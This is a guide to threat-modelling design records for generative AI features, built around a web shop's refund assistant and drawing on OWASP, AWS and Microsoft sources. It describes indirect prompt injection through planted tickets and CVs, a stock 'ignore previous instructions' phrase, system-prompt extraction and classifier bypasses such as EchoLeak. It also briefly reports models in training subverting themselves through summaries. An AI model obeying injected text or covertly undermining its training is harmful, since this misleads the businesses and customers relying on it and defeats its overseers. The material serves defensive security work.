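# Threat-modelling design records for generative AI features

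## What a threat-modelling design record is and why generative AI needs its own

Threat modelling means looking for security problems in software while it is still being designed and is easy to change. A team draws the system, works out how someone could attack it or how it could fail, and decides what to do about each possibility. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen practitioners, defines it in *What is threat modeling?* as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics".

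A threat-modelling design record is the written result of threat modelling for one feature, meaning one product function, such as a support assistant inside a web shop. The team writes it before building the feature, keeps it with the other design documents and updates it when the feature changes. It covers what could go wrong, what will stop it, and the residual risk, which is the danger that remains after all the planned controls. A named person accepts that risk. Teams wrote such records long before chatbots existed, but a feature that contains a generative model needs a different kind of record.

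### Four questions and a drawing

Most modern threat modelling follows four questions that Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) defends the wording of each. The first is "What are we working on?", because teams that ask what they are building drift into analysing the whole product, including parts that nobody wants to reopen. The second, "What can go wrong?", avoids the word "threat" because people argue over what counts as one. The third is "What are we going to do about it?" A team can reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or pass it to someone else, and sometimes it should drop part of the feature. Shostack's example is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents, which the company never uses again but must keep secure. The last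 question is "Did we do a good job?" The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, which Shostack co-wrote, softened this to "a good enough job" with beginners in mind.

To answer the first question, teams usually draw a data flow diagram. It shows processes (running programs), data stores (files and databases), data flows (the arrows between them) and interactors (the people and outside systems at the edges). *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues for Microsoft's developer magazine, adds a dotted line for the trust boundary, where data or control passes between parties that the designers trust differently.

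Their worked example is a system that collects accounting files from salespeople's laptops, analyses them on a central server and produces weekly reports. The trust boundary runs between the laptops and the server. In their first drawing, sales data went into the analysis database but nobody read it. The customer had not mentioned any readers, so a designer might have considered them out of scope, but they matter for security and the second drawing has to include them. The second drawing also reduces the laptops to plain interactors, because an attacker on the far side of the boundary does not have to use the company's software.

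The article addresses the second question with STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. The definitions below follow Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*.

| Category | Meaning | In the sales-file system |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Another company poses as the collection server and receives the files |
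| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | Someone alters a file on its way across the internet |
| Repudiation | Denying responsibility for an action | A salesperson overwrites old figures and denies it |
| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | A competitor reads the list of salespeople |
| Denial of service | Overwhelming the system | An attacker makes the server unreachable on the last day of the quarter |
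| Elevation of privilege | Having permissions one should not have | An attacker gets the collection process to run the attacker's own code |

The analyst then checks each element of the diagram in turn. A process can suffer all six threats. Data flows and data stores can suffer tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and interactors are open to spoofing and repudiation. This is slow, but without it a team finds only the threats its members happen to remember.

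### One request through a generative feature

A customer logs in to the web shop and tells the support assistant that a blender arrived broken and they want their money back.

The shop's own code receives the message and assembles the context, which is all the text, images and other data the model gets for one call. Here the context holds the developers' standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new message. The code also searches the shop's document store for relevant passages, perhaps the returns policy and a few old support tickets about the same blender, and adds them to the context. This step is the "retrieval" in retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

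The model receives the whole bundle as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and produces more tokens, one after another. These may form a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is a request that software run a named function with given arguments, for instance to look up order 4471. The shop's software, not the model, runs the lookup, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The next output may be another tool call, this time to refund £39. A model that chooses and makes tool calls over several steps is an agent. At the end, the reply goes to the customer's browser and a summary of the case goes into the ticket system, where a later search may retrieve it for another customer with a broken blender.

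All of this fits on a data flow diagram. The customer is an interactor, the shop's code and the model are processes, and the tickets and orders sit in data stores. An analyst could apply STRIDE to the diagram and produce a reasonable list of threats, such as stolen logins, altered orders and a flood of requests. But the arrow from the ticket store to the model looks like any other, even though it can carry commands as well as data.

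### Data that works as an instruction

Older software can keep instructions and data apart. When a web form passes a surname to a database through a parameterised query, the database engine will never treat the surname as a command, whatever the visitor typed. Language models have no equivalent. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and at that level there is no difference between an instruction and data. Microsoft's 2026 guidance on threat-modelling AI systems starts from the same fact, which it describes as "a single input stream". It adds that developers optimise models to be helpful and compliant, so a model tends to follow an instruction, even one that appears where there should only be data.

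Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the feature, say by telling the support assistant to forget its rules and approve the refund. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves the text in content that the model will read later, and need not touch the feature. David C gives the example of a CV with a hidden line telling the recruiter's model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) described the indirect form and demonstrated it on Bing's chat and on purpose-built applications, showing that retrieved text could change what an application did and which other services it called.

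In the web shop, an attacker could open a ticket about a blender and include a line telling any assistant that reads it to send a full refund to a certain account. When an honest customer asks about the same blender weeks later, the search retrieves the planted ticket.

This attack is hard to place in a STRIDE category. It most resembles elevation of privilege, because a stranger can now use the assistant's power to issue refunds, but an analyst who looks for that in software bugs and stolen accounts will find neither. The attacker didn't spoof a login, and writing the ticket wasn't tampering, since the shop invites anyone to write one.

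The limited evidence available suggests that analysts do miss some generative AI threats in practice. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied three methods that other researchers had already adapted to AI to a small company's system, which reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. The study compared the findings with a list of the ten main risks in language-model applications from OWASP, a security non-profit. The method built on STRIDE identified no prompt-injection threat at any of the four AI-assisted processes, while the other two methods identified the threat at all four. None of the three identified excessive agency (giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs) or unsafe handling of the model's output.

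The study covered one system, and the researchers conservatively matched threats to the list themselves. The STRIDE-based method includes "evasion", meaning crafted input that changes a model's behaviour, and a more generous reader might have counted it as prompt injection. The gap on agency is harder to attribute to conservative matching. Seven of the company's developers read the results, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener".

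OWASP's ranking has moved in the same direction. In its August 2026 edition, practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year running, and excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. But prompt injection would not have made the top ten by recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes this to teams fighting it hard, so that fewer clean cases reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers were not yet trying it often.

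### Varying outputs and travelling failures

Microsoft's guidance also drops the assumption that a program does the same thing every time. A model can give different outputs to the same input, so passing a test once shows little, and the team has to consider the range of possible behaviour, including behaviour that is rare and bad.

This undermines the usual way of ranking risks, which multiplies how bad a failure would be by how likely it is. Microsoft argues that the resulting score gives false comfort at scale, because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. That would require billions of daily interactions. A shop's AI assistant with 20,000 requests a day would hit such a failure about once every seven weeks if it occurred by chance. But attackers don't rely on chance. Hernan and colleagues pointed out twenty years ago that a one-in-a-billion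 flaw in ordinary software is no comfort when someone can set up the exact conditions that trigger it. Microsoft advises using impact to decide what gets attention first and likelihood only to choose the response. Staff can deal with a rare disaster by hand, but frequent failures need automatic controls.

Tools and memory then let a failure spread to later steps. A plain chatbot's bad output is only text, but in the shop the planted ticket leads to a refund and then to a case summary, which may repeat the attacker's line. If it does, the line is stored in the shop's records, where it looks like the assistant's work and a later search can retrieve it.

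That is a problem for anyone used to trusting whatever stays inside a boundary. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) builds on a STRIDE analysis of a healthcare assistant. The analysis treated flows across trust boundaries as possible attack paths and assumed flows within them were secure. The analysts drew eight boundaries, so the assumption covered fairly little. With a single boundary, as in the sales-file system, the poisoned summary would be entirely on the trusted side. Microsoft's remedy is to treat prompt assembly as a separate security boundary, because prompts mix text from sources that deserve very different levels of trust. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs agents, splits STRIDE's "tampering" in two for a related reason. Attacker-controlled data can enter either where the software builds the prompt or where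 it dispatches tool calls and loads new skills, and different components protect those two places.

STRIDE remains useful for generative AI. The shop still has to worry about stolen logins, and the healthcare analysts kept the six categories and added a class of conversational threats. Microsoft overstates how much has changed when it writes that traditional threat modelling assumes "risks can be 100% mitigated". Hernan and colleagues told readers to continue until they were comfortable with the remaining threats, and admitted that nobody could prove a design secure. Generative AI differs in how much risk remains. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a fix as effective as parameterised queries are against SQL injection. A designer therefore has to assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong person, and to reduce the blast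 radius, which is the most harm that one failure can cause given the limits in place.

### One record per feature

The size of the blast radius depends far more on the feature than on the model. Once a model can call tools, David C writes, the impact of prompt injection is the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. The web shop might use one and the same model in three places:

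| Feature | What the model reads | What it can do or write to | What a successful injection achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting help for product descriptions | Text that a staff member pastes in | A draft that the staff member edits | An odd sentence, probably deleted |
| Support assistant without tools | Returns policy, old tickets | A reply in the customer's browser | False advice, perhaps details from other people's tickets |
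| Support assistant with refunds | The same, plus order records | Refunds, case summaries | Money, and a foothold in records that later calls will read |

A single record for "the model" would have to cover all three and would be too vague to help with any of them. Microsoft wants teams to decide early which actions a system should never take. That question has no answer for the model in general, but it has a good one for the refund assistant, which must never send money anywhere except to the account that paid.

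Severity scores also depend on the setting. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review that applies STRIDE to several language-model scenarios, scores a token-wasting attack higher in one scenario than in its general catalogue. The catalogue score is for an attacker with high privileges, but in that scenario the attacker needs none.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommended threat modelling by feature before the current wave of generative products. Its *SEC01-BP07 Identify and prioritize risks using a threat model* (2022) recommends working at the level of a workload or a workload feature, where the team has all the context it needs. AWS's *Threat modeling for generative AI applications* begins with how much agency the team intends to give the model. In practice, most product teams rent their model from a supplier and cannot change it. In the study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, developers rated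 the method that treats models as a main attack surface as less effective. The researchers suggest this may be because the developers' company builds no models of its own.

Splitting the work by feature can miss threats because, as Hernan and colleagues warned, they often appear only when systems are joined. In the planted-ticket attack, for example, the ticket form's team and the assistant's team could each have a record that shows no problems, even though the attack passes from the form to the assistant. Shostack is willing to miss some of these threats. He observes that analysts who look for such combinations examine ever larger systems, and that teams can act on a shrinking share of what they find. A precaution that takes less work is for each record to name the data stores that its feature shares with others and everyone who can write to them.

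## The entries a record must contain

AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* treats a threat model as complete once it contains data flow diagrams, threat statements and mitigations. Microsoft tells teams to document trust boundaries and tool permissions during design. A record for a generative feature should have all of these, plus entries for what the model reads and where its output goes, for a total of fourteen entries.

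| Entry | What the team writes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and owner | What the feature does, for whom, and who keeps the record up to date | Lets a reviewer judge whether the feature has more access than its job needs |
| Assets | The data, money and services that a failure could harm | Gives every threat something specific to damage |
| Forbidden actions | What the feature must never do, whatever the model produces | Settles the limits before anyone chooses tools |
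| Data flow diagram | Each step from request to response, with trust boundaries and shared data stores | Shows where strangers' text gets in |
| Inference surface | Every input, setting and output of a model call that someone outside the team can influence or observe | Brings up inputs that are easy to forget, such as the name of an attached file |
| Isolation boundary | The rule that decides which stored documents may enter a given context, and the component that enforces it | Keeps one customer's documents out of another's answers |
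| Action allow-list | The tool calls that the model may make, with everything else refused | Limits what a fooled model can do |
| Output sinks | Every place that receives model output and interprets it, such as a browser, a database or a shell (a program that runs typed commands) | Shows where text could start to act as code |
| Threat statements | One sentence per threat, in a fixed form | Makes threats comparable and hard to leave vague |
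| Numbered mitigations | Each control, with an identifier and the threats it addresses | Shows which threats have no control |
| Logging | What the software records, for how long, and who looks at it | Lets the team detect and reconstruct an attack |
| Residual risk | What can still go wrong, who accepted it and when | Makes one person answerable for the decision |
| Tests | At least one check for each mitigation | Shows whether the controls work |
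| Review triggers | The changes that reopen the record | Stops the record from going out of date |

The first entry is also a good place for background. AWS recommends noting how critical the system is, what kinds of data it handles, how the team expects people to use it and why the team made its main design choices. Assumptions are easy to leave out because they seem obvious at the time. For example, the web shop's team might assume that only logged-in customers can open tickets. If a colleague later opens the form to the public, the planted-ticket attack becomes easier, and someone may notice this if the assumption was written down. AWS recommends that the people closest to the application own the document, with support from security staff.

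A record must list forbidden actions even though the allow-list already blocks everything that isn't on it, because an allowed tool can still do a forbidden thing. The refund assistant needs its refund tool, so the tool is on the allow-list, but the same tool could send money to a stranger. The forbidden-actions entry describes the outcome to prevent, which is money going anywhere except to the account that paid. The allow-list then has to restrict the tool's arguments as well as its name.

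A team can answer "none" under any entry, but it shouldn't leave one blank. The shop's feature for drafting product descriptions has no tools, so the team enters "none" for its allow-list. That answer is still useful because anyone who later adds a tool will have to change it.

The record must list what the feature logs and state the level of logging the team chose. AWS advises teams to weigh the pros and cons, choose a level and make their incident plans match it. If the shop stores the full context of every call, an investigator can find the planted ticket that caused a bad refund. But the log then contains a copy of everything customers told the assistant, so it belongs on the diagram as a data store and in the list of assets.

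### Threat statements and their controls

AWS writes each threat as one sentence with five parts. A threat source, with certain prerequisites, can take a threat action, which leads to an impact and harms particular assets. For the planted ticket, the sentence might be:

> A stranger (*source*) who can open a support ticket (*prerequisite*) can plant an instruction that the assistant later retrieves and follows (*action*), which leads to a refund to the wrong account (*impact*), reducing the shop's funds and the accuracy of its case records (*assets*).

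"Prompt injection" on its own would be a much worse entry, because it doesn't identify anything the team could change. Almost every part of the full sentence points to a control. The team could keep unreviewed tickets out of the search, which removes the prerequisite. It could also make the refund service ignore any account number the model supplies, which removes the impact even when the model follows the injected instructions.

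The last two parts matter because they can change which remedy works. AWS gives two examples from a healthcare application in which the attacker and the method are nearly identical: someone with access to the public application injects malicious prompts. In one, the application returns other patients' data, and in the other it deletes the data. A good backup would help only with the deletion.

The form suits attacks better than accidents. When a model misstates the returns policy, there is no attacker to put in the first slot. An ordinary customer can fill it instead, which reads a little oddly but still records the threat: "A customer who asks about an unusual case can receive a confident wrong answer, which leads to a refused refund and harms the customer and the shop's reputation."

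AWS also suggests breaking the most serious threats into attack steps. For the planted ticket, the attacker opens the ticket, a later search retrieves it, the model follows the hidden line, and the shop's software runs the refund. The team can then attach a mitigation to a particular step and see which steps have none.

Each mitigation gets a number, so that several threats can refer to the same control without each describing it slightly differently. In AWS's sample list, M-006 is a permission check on high-risk actions that keeps the authentication details out of the prompt, and M-007 is least privilege, which means giving every component only the access it needs.

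According to AWS, every threat should ideally have at least one preventive control, which stops the attack, and one detective control, which reveals that it is happening or has happened. In the shop, the refund service could pay only to the original card, and a daily report could list every refund that the assistant proposed after reading another customer's ticket. The report would be useful even if the payment rule never failed, because it would show whether anyone was attempting the attack.

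AWS's own sample doesn't quite follow this advice. It lists seven mitigations, including fixed database queries, input filtering and a smaller context, but none is plainly detective. The closest is a filter that checks whether the output is relevant to the user. A team that copies the list will probably end up with only preventive mitigations.

AWS observes that some controls, such as least privilege, apply to almost every threat, and that a control covering 90% of them is a good one to put in place first. That is sensible, but if that control breaks, all the threats it covers can return at once. The detective control for those threats should therefore run separately from it. If the refund service both enforces the payment rule and writes the only report on it, one bug can disable both the enforcement and the report.

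### OWASP's 2026 list

Teams rarely need to list threats from scratch, and usually start from OWASP's Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications. The table shows how the August 2026 edition changed the order, and the last column suggests which entry in the record would cover each risk.

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | Main entry in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Inference surface |
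| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Isolation boundary |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Action allow-list |
| 4 | Supply chain: compromised models, data or components from outside | 3 | Data flow diagram |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning: corrupting what a model learns from | 4 | Data flow diagram |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption: requests that run up huge costs or exhaust the service | 10 | Numbered mitigations |
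| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Output sinks |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure: leaking instructions or tool descriptions not meant for users | 7 | Assets |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses: flaws in the numerical index behind many RAG searches | 8 | Isolation boundary |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Output sinks |

Earlier editions relied on the judgement of practitioners. For this one, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built classifiers to sort the records, 6,639 of which contained enough detail. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told the software-security company ReversingLabs that for the first time in three years there was enough data to influence the decisions.

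The practitioners' vote still counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, because the project leaders think one noisy year of data shouldn't override the judgement of people who do this work. The incident data can move an entry when it differs sharply from the vote, but the vote can still outweigh it. Prompt injection, for example, stayed first despite its low incident count.

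Misinformation shows the opposite pattern. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. This was the widest gap on the list, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a company that sells application-security tools. The suggested explanation is that people still picture a wrong answer in a chat window, where a reader might catch it, whereas in newer systems the answer feeds another program. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant files a critical ticket for a vulnerability that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

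Excessive agency rose because companies now give models tools, permissions and memory, and both the vote and the incidents supported a higher ranking. In OWASP (2026), the project's own announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which the vote and the incidents agree most clearly. It rose three places and unbounded consumption rose four, so Invicti is wrong to call it the biggest climb on the list. Many of the people interpreting the list also sell something related to it. Wilson is an executive at the security company Exabeam, and Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, advises readers to keep both of Wilson's roles in mind.

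OWASP moved improper output handling down five places but widened its definition. The entry now covers terminals that obey control codes hidden in text, and programs that automatically fetch links in a model's answer, which can send data to an attacker. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP tool, told ReversingLabs that the risk fell because everything above it had become more urgent, not because output handling had become safe.

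A ranking can't show whether that is true. All five risks that were below output handling in 2025 are now above it, including two that dropped a place. The same order would result if the other risks had grown or if people had become less worried about output. In either case, a browser would be no safer with a model's output than it was in 2025.

A designer can use the list to check for missing topics, but not to decide how serious a risk is in a particular feature. Excessive agency ranks third across the industry but barely arises in the shop's drafting tool, which can't take actions. For a feature that passes model output to a shell, the tenth-ranked risk should probably come first. The incident data also has a bias that more records won't remove, because vulnerability databases capture flaws in published software well but are much less likely to include an assistant that gave one shop's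 customers each other's addresses.

The list is also limited to models that work as components of an application. A separate OWASP list, first published in December 2025, covers agents. Invicti recommends using both lists for anything close to an agent, which would include the refund assistant.

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disputes the concern over excessive agency. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps, and that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance when the agent produces it afresh on every run. He prefers systems that detect failures quickly and adapt. This is a good argument for detective controls but a weaker one against an allow-list. The shop can refuse a refund to a stranger without predicting how its assistant might come to propose it. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, told the same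 publication that permissions can be deterministic even when the model isn't.

### What three published methods missed

A team that follows a published method still needs all fourteen entries, because the method may miss threats on OWASP's list. The best available evidence for this is the study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, in which a STRIDE-based method identified no prompt-injection threats.

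The researchers searched a database of academic papers in June 2025, found 337 candidates and kept eight after two rounds of screening. They wanted methods designed for generative AI and already tried on a case study. Only two qualified, so they relaxed the second requirement to get a third.

The STRIDE-based AI-as-a-Service framework lists threats to four groups of assets: data, model, environment and process. ADMIn starts from known attacks on datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI adds prompts and pre-trained models to the data flow diagram. It also uses software to build attack graphs, drawing on public collections of AI threats.

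The test case was a German company's email-processing system, which also prepares customer records and displays its market reports on dashboards. The full diagram had ten processes, seven data stores, 27 data flows and two outside parties. The analysis covered the four processes that used AI and the flows in and out of them.

The researchers compared the methods' results with the 2025 edition of OWASP's list. They marked vector and embedding weaknesses as not applicable, which left nine categories. All three methods found threats of information disclosure, poisoning and unbounded consumption. The STRIDE-based method found no others on the list, while the other two also found prompt injection. All three missed the remaining five categories: excessive agency, improper output handling, supply chain, system prompt leakage and misinformation.

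The gap on output handling is odd because the methods did examine the model's output. ADMIn flagged outgoing flows that might reveal sensitive data, and ThreatFinderAI flagged poisoning on three of them. But the methods did not identify the threat that the receiving program might interpret the output unsafely, even though the system's reports go to customers through dashboards.

This is the main reason to make output sinks and the action allow-list compulsory. An analyst who has to list every program that interprets the model's output will at least look at the dashboard. None of the fourteen entries is dedicated to the supply chain, and all three methods missed it, so the diagram should show the model's supplier and any borrowed components as outside parties. For misinformation, the researchers want threat models to show where a flawed output could travel and who is responsible for checking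 it. A team can record both next to each sink.

The study covered only one system, and it can't show how many real threats the methods missed because nobody had a complete list of that system's weaknesses. The system may also have had little agency for the methods to find, since a workflow tool directed its steps.

The seven developers rated the three methods on seven qualities, using a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven, including the effort of regular use. All three did worst on threats that involve people as well as software, such as people relying too heavily on a model's answer. The developers consistently chose prompt injection, data poisoning and information disclosure as the most valuable findings.

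These ratings are first impressions from developers who had read a report on the methods but had not applied any of them, so the score for effort is a guess. The report also included the comparison with OWASP's list, and reading that a method covered more categories might have led developers to rate it as better at finding threats.

The developers' comments on adoption are more useful, because they know their own working day. They wanted short training sessions, clear ownership, checklists and a connection to their ticketing system, and one said that "templates would make it so much easier". The study didn't test a template with compulsory entries, so it doesn't prove that one would help developers find more threats. But a template takes little effort to try, and the two entries address gaps that all three methods left.

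### Deciding what to fix first

A finished list of threats may be too long to deal with at once. AWS lets each organisation decide what to address first. Some start with the control that addresses the most threats, and others start with the threats that carry the highest risk, judged by likelihood and impact. The second approach conflicts with Microsoft's position that impact should set the order and likelihood should shape the response.

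Ranking threats by likelihood times impact can give the opposite order to ranking them by impact alone. Suppose the shop's assistant misstates the returns policy 200 times a month, at an average cost of £5 each time, and the team expects one successful attack on refunds every ten years, at a cost of £60,000. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives £1,000 a month for the misstatements and £500 for the attack, so the misstatements rank first, although the attack ranks first by impact alone.

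The figures are not equally reliable, though. The shop can sample its logs and count misstatements, but the ten-year figure is a guess about what a stranger will decide to do. If the right figure is one year, the attack costs £5,000 a month and the order reverses. A published technique or a disgruntled customer could change the figure overnight.

Ranking by impact has problems too. Someone can imagine a disaster for nearly any feature with tools, and if every threat is a potential disaster, the ranking is useless. Teams can avoid this by estimating impact with the existing limits in place. If the payment system never lets the assistant refund more than £200 a day in total, the worst case is a loss of £200 for each day that nobody notices, so the attack might rank lower. Ranking by impact can also place small, frequent failures too low, including misinformation, which OWASP's incident data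 suggests practitioners already underrate.

In its scale for reported vulnerabilities in AI systems, Microsoft bases severity on security impact but also considers likelihood, in the form of how easy the flaw is to exploit. An engineer can check ease of exploitation because the scale covers flaws that someone has already found, but at the design stage there is often nothing to check yet.

A reasonable compromise is to multiply likelihood by impact for accidents, where the team can measure a rate, and to score attacks by impact. Either way, the record should give likelihood and impact separately, with the evidence for each. Readers can't tell from a single score of 12 out of 25 which factor was a guess, so they can't correct it when better information arrives.

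### Standards and law

The UK government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The code expects developers and the organisations that run AI systems to analyse threats, including attacks specific to AI, and to review that analysis regularly. Developers should also keep an audit trail of the system's design and document their data, models and prompts. About a year later, the European standards body ETSI turned the code's thirteen principles into a standard, EN 304 223. A company can choose to follow the standard, or a customer can require it in a contract. A record with the fourteen entries would provide much of the written evidence, although the code also covers matters such as staff training that don't belong in a record for one feature.

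The EU's AI Act is binding, but its heaviest documentation duties apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk. A tool that screens CVs is normally high-risk, whereas a shop's refund assistant probably isn't. The provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation before putting the system on the market and keep the documentation up to date. The provider must also run a continuing risk-management process and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. These duties start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws.

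The logging entry is also affected by another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours when someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in a product, and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Constantin reports penalties of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027 and includes a duty to keep a written assessment of each product's cybersecurity risks. The Act governs products, not how a company deploys an agent, so it matters more to a firm that sells software with a built-in assistant than to a shop that runs one on its website. The software firm's logging entry should record who reads the alerts at weekends, so that the firm can meet the 24-hour deadline.

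## The inference surface of a feature

The record's "inference surface" entry lists whatever outsiders can influence or observe in a model call. Inference means running a trained model to get an output. "Inference surface" is a working label rather than a standard security term, and it is narrower than "attack surface", which covers every point where an attacker can reach a system. The narrower label helps because text often reaches a model through places nobody designed as entrances, such as the delivery notes on an order.

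A team can take the inventory by following one model call from beginning to end. For the web shop's refund assistant, the inputs might look like this:

| Input | Who can write it | Trusted? | Marking in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the developers' standing instructions) | The shop's developers | Yes | System or developer message |
| User text | Any customer | For requests, but not for changes to the rules | User message |
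| Files and images | The customer, or whoever made the file | No | Separate item labelled as an attachment |
| Retrieved passages | Staff for the returns policy, anyone for tickets | No | Tool message with source and author |
| Tool descriptions | The shop's developers or an outside supplier | Only after review | Tool definitions, usually next to the system prompt |
| Tool results | The order system, but customers fill in some fields | No | Tool message with the free-text fields labelled |
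| Memory and case summaries | The model, using everything it has read | No | Tool message labelled as model-written |

"Trusted" here means that the model is supposed to follow instructions in the text, not that the text is accurate. The returns policy may be correct in every detail, but the assistant should use it as information and follow the instructions in the system prompt.

The second column takes the most work because people tend to answer with the name of a system. An answer like "the order database" sounds safe, even though customers type the delivery notes it contains.

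Tool descriptions deserve more suspicion than they usually get. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, lists tool definitions as part of the system message, which has the highest authority. A supplier who writes the description of a third-party tool may therefore be writing in the most trusted part of the context. The team should pin the version it has reviewed and treat any new wording as a change to the feature.

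Memory needs the same suspicion. According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 edition widened its definition of prompt injection to include memory persistence and attacks that cross between media such as text and images. Memory can also go wrong without an attacker. In a process developers call compaction, an agent running short of context space summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* describes a 2026 report in which OpenAI caught some models in training deliberately subverting themselves through these summaries.

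The settings and exits need a shorter list:

| Part of the call | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, and whether the provider can replace it without notice |
| Provider and region | Which company runs the model, and in which countries it processes and stores data |
| Limits | The maximum input, output, number of calls and daily cost |
| Answer | Who sees it, and which program displays it |
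| Tool call | Which service receives the arguments, and whether it passes them to anyone else |
| Log | Who can read it, and when the software deletes it |
| Cache (a stored result kept for reuse) | Which users share it |

### How the context loses its labels

When a customer writes about a broken blender, the software typically builds the context like this:

1. The shop's code loads the system prompt and tool descriptions.
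2. It adds the earlier conversation, or a summary, and anything relevant from memory.
3. It adds the new message and the contents of any attachment.
4. It searches the document store and copies in the passages that match best.
5. The provider's software puts markers around each message to show its role, such as system, user or tool.
6. A program called a tokeniser turns everything, including the markers, into one sequence of numbers for the model.
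7. After each tool call, the shop's code adds the result and sends the longer sequence back to the model.

The ticket store records each ticket's author, but search code often copies only the text, so the author's identity is lost before the text reaches the model. The role markers are also coarse, because a stranger's ticket and the official returns policy may both arrive as tool results. A team can fix both problems by keeping passages separate and labelling each with its source and author. Those labels have to come from the database, since anyone can type "written by staff" into a ticket.

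Even when text has the correct label, the model may not represent it that way internally. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built "role probes", simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in five different role markers, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then tested the probes on a short conversation about gardening, using a small open model.

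The probes gave the model's reasoning text an average score of 85% for being the model's own reasoning when the markers were correct, 83% when there were no markers, and 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as user text. The score depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the markers.

The scores also predicted behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. Probes need access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't repeat this measurement on most commercial models. Still, a team should treat its labels as hints to the model. Labels are much more dependable when ordinary software uses them, for example to block any passage whose author is unknown.

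### Hidden context exposure

The hidden context on OWASP's list includes the system prompt, tool descriptions and retrieved passages. SecureFlag advises designers to assume that attackers can discover this context. It says exposure becomes a security problem when it reveals secrets, policy logic, tool definitions or other details that make an attacker more capable.

Telling the model to keep a secret works most of the time. In the study by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5-Mini scored 98% to 99% on a password-guarding test before extra training. But the researchers also hired people to attack a version that had been given extra training, using tasks that included guarding PINs and passwords, and the attackers succeeded on 11.7% of the tasks. That figure covers all 19 types of task, so the rate for secrets alone could be higher or lower, but even the lower rate would be far too high for a real password.

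Passwords and access keys therefore belong in the software that runs the tools, where the model never receives them. Business rules are harder to remove. Suppose the refund assistant's system prompt includes a rule that claims under £30 don't need a photo. A customer who extracts the prompt can then claim £29 for a blender that works. The shop could move the rule into the refund service, which would return only whether each claim needs a photo. A persistent customer might still work out the threshold by experiment, but that takes longer and leaves a record of odd claims.

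The shop can check its system prompt by imagining the full text published on its help page. If that would cause only mild embarrassment, the prompt is probably fine.

### How well the defences work

Developers have three main defences against injected instructions: marking untrusted text, training the model to rank instructions by source, and running a classifier to detect attacks.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, reports that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published defences. Fixed attacks, which the testers prepare in advance, succeeded 28% of the time against Spotlighting, a method of marking untrusted text, and 21% of the time against a "sandwich" that repeats the trusted instruction after the untrusted text. Against four classifiers, they succeeded between 0% and 26% of the time. Against two methods that train the model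 to separate instructions from data, they succeeded 5% and 62% of the time.

Attackers who adapt to a defence defeat most of the published ones.

Classifiers have also failed in commercial products. In January 2025 the security company Aim Labs reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could leak private data after a user received a malicious email. Willison explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that Microsoft had classifiers to catch such emails, but this one got past them. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. A stricter classifier would catch more attacks, but it would also stop some honest customers, such as one who writes to a shop, "Ignore my last message and refund the other order."

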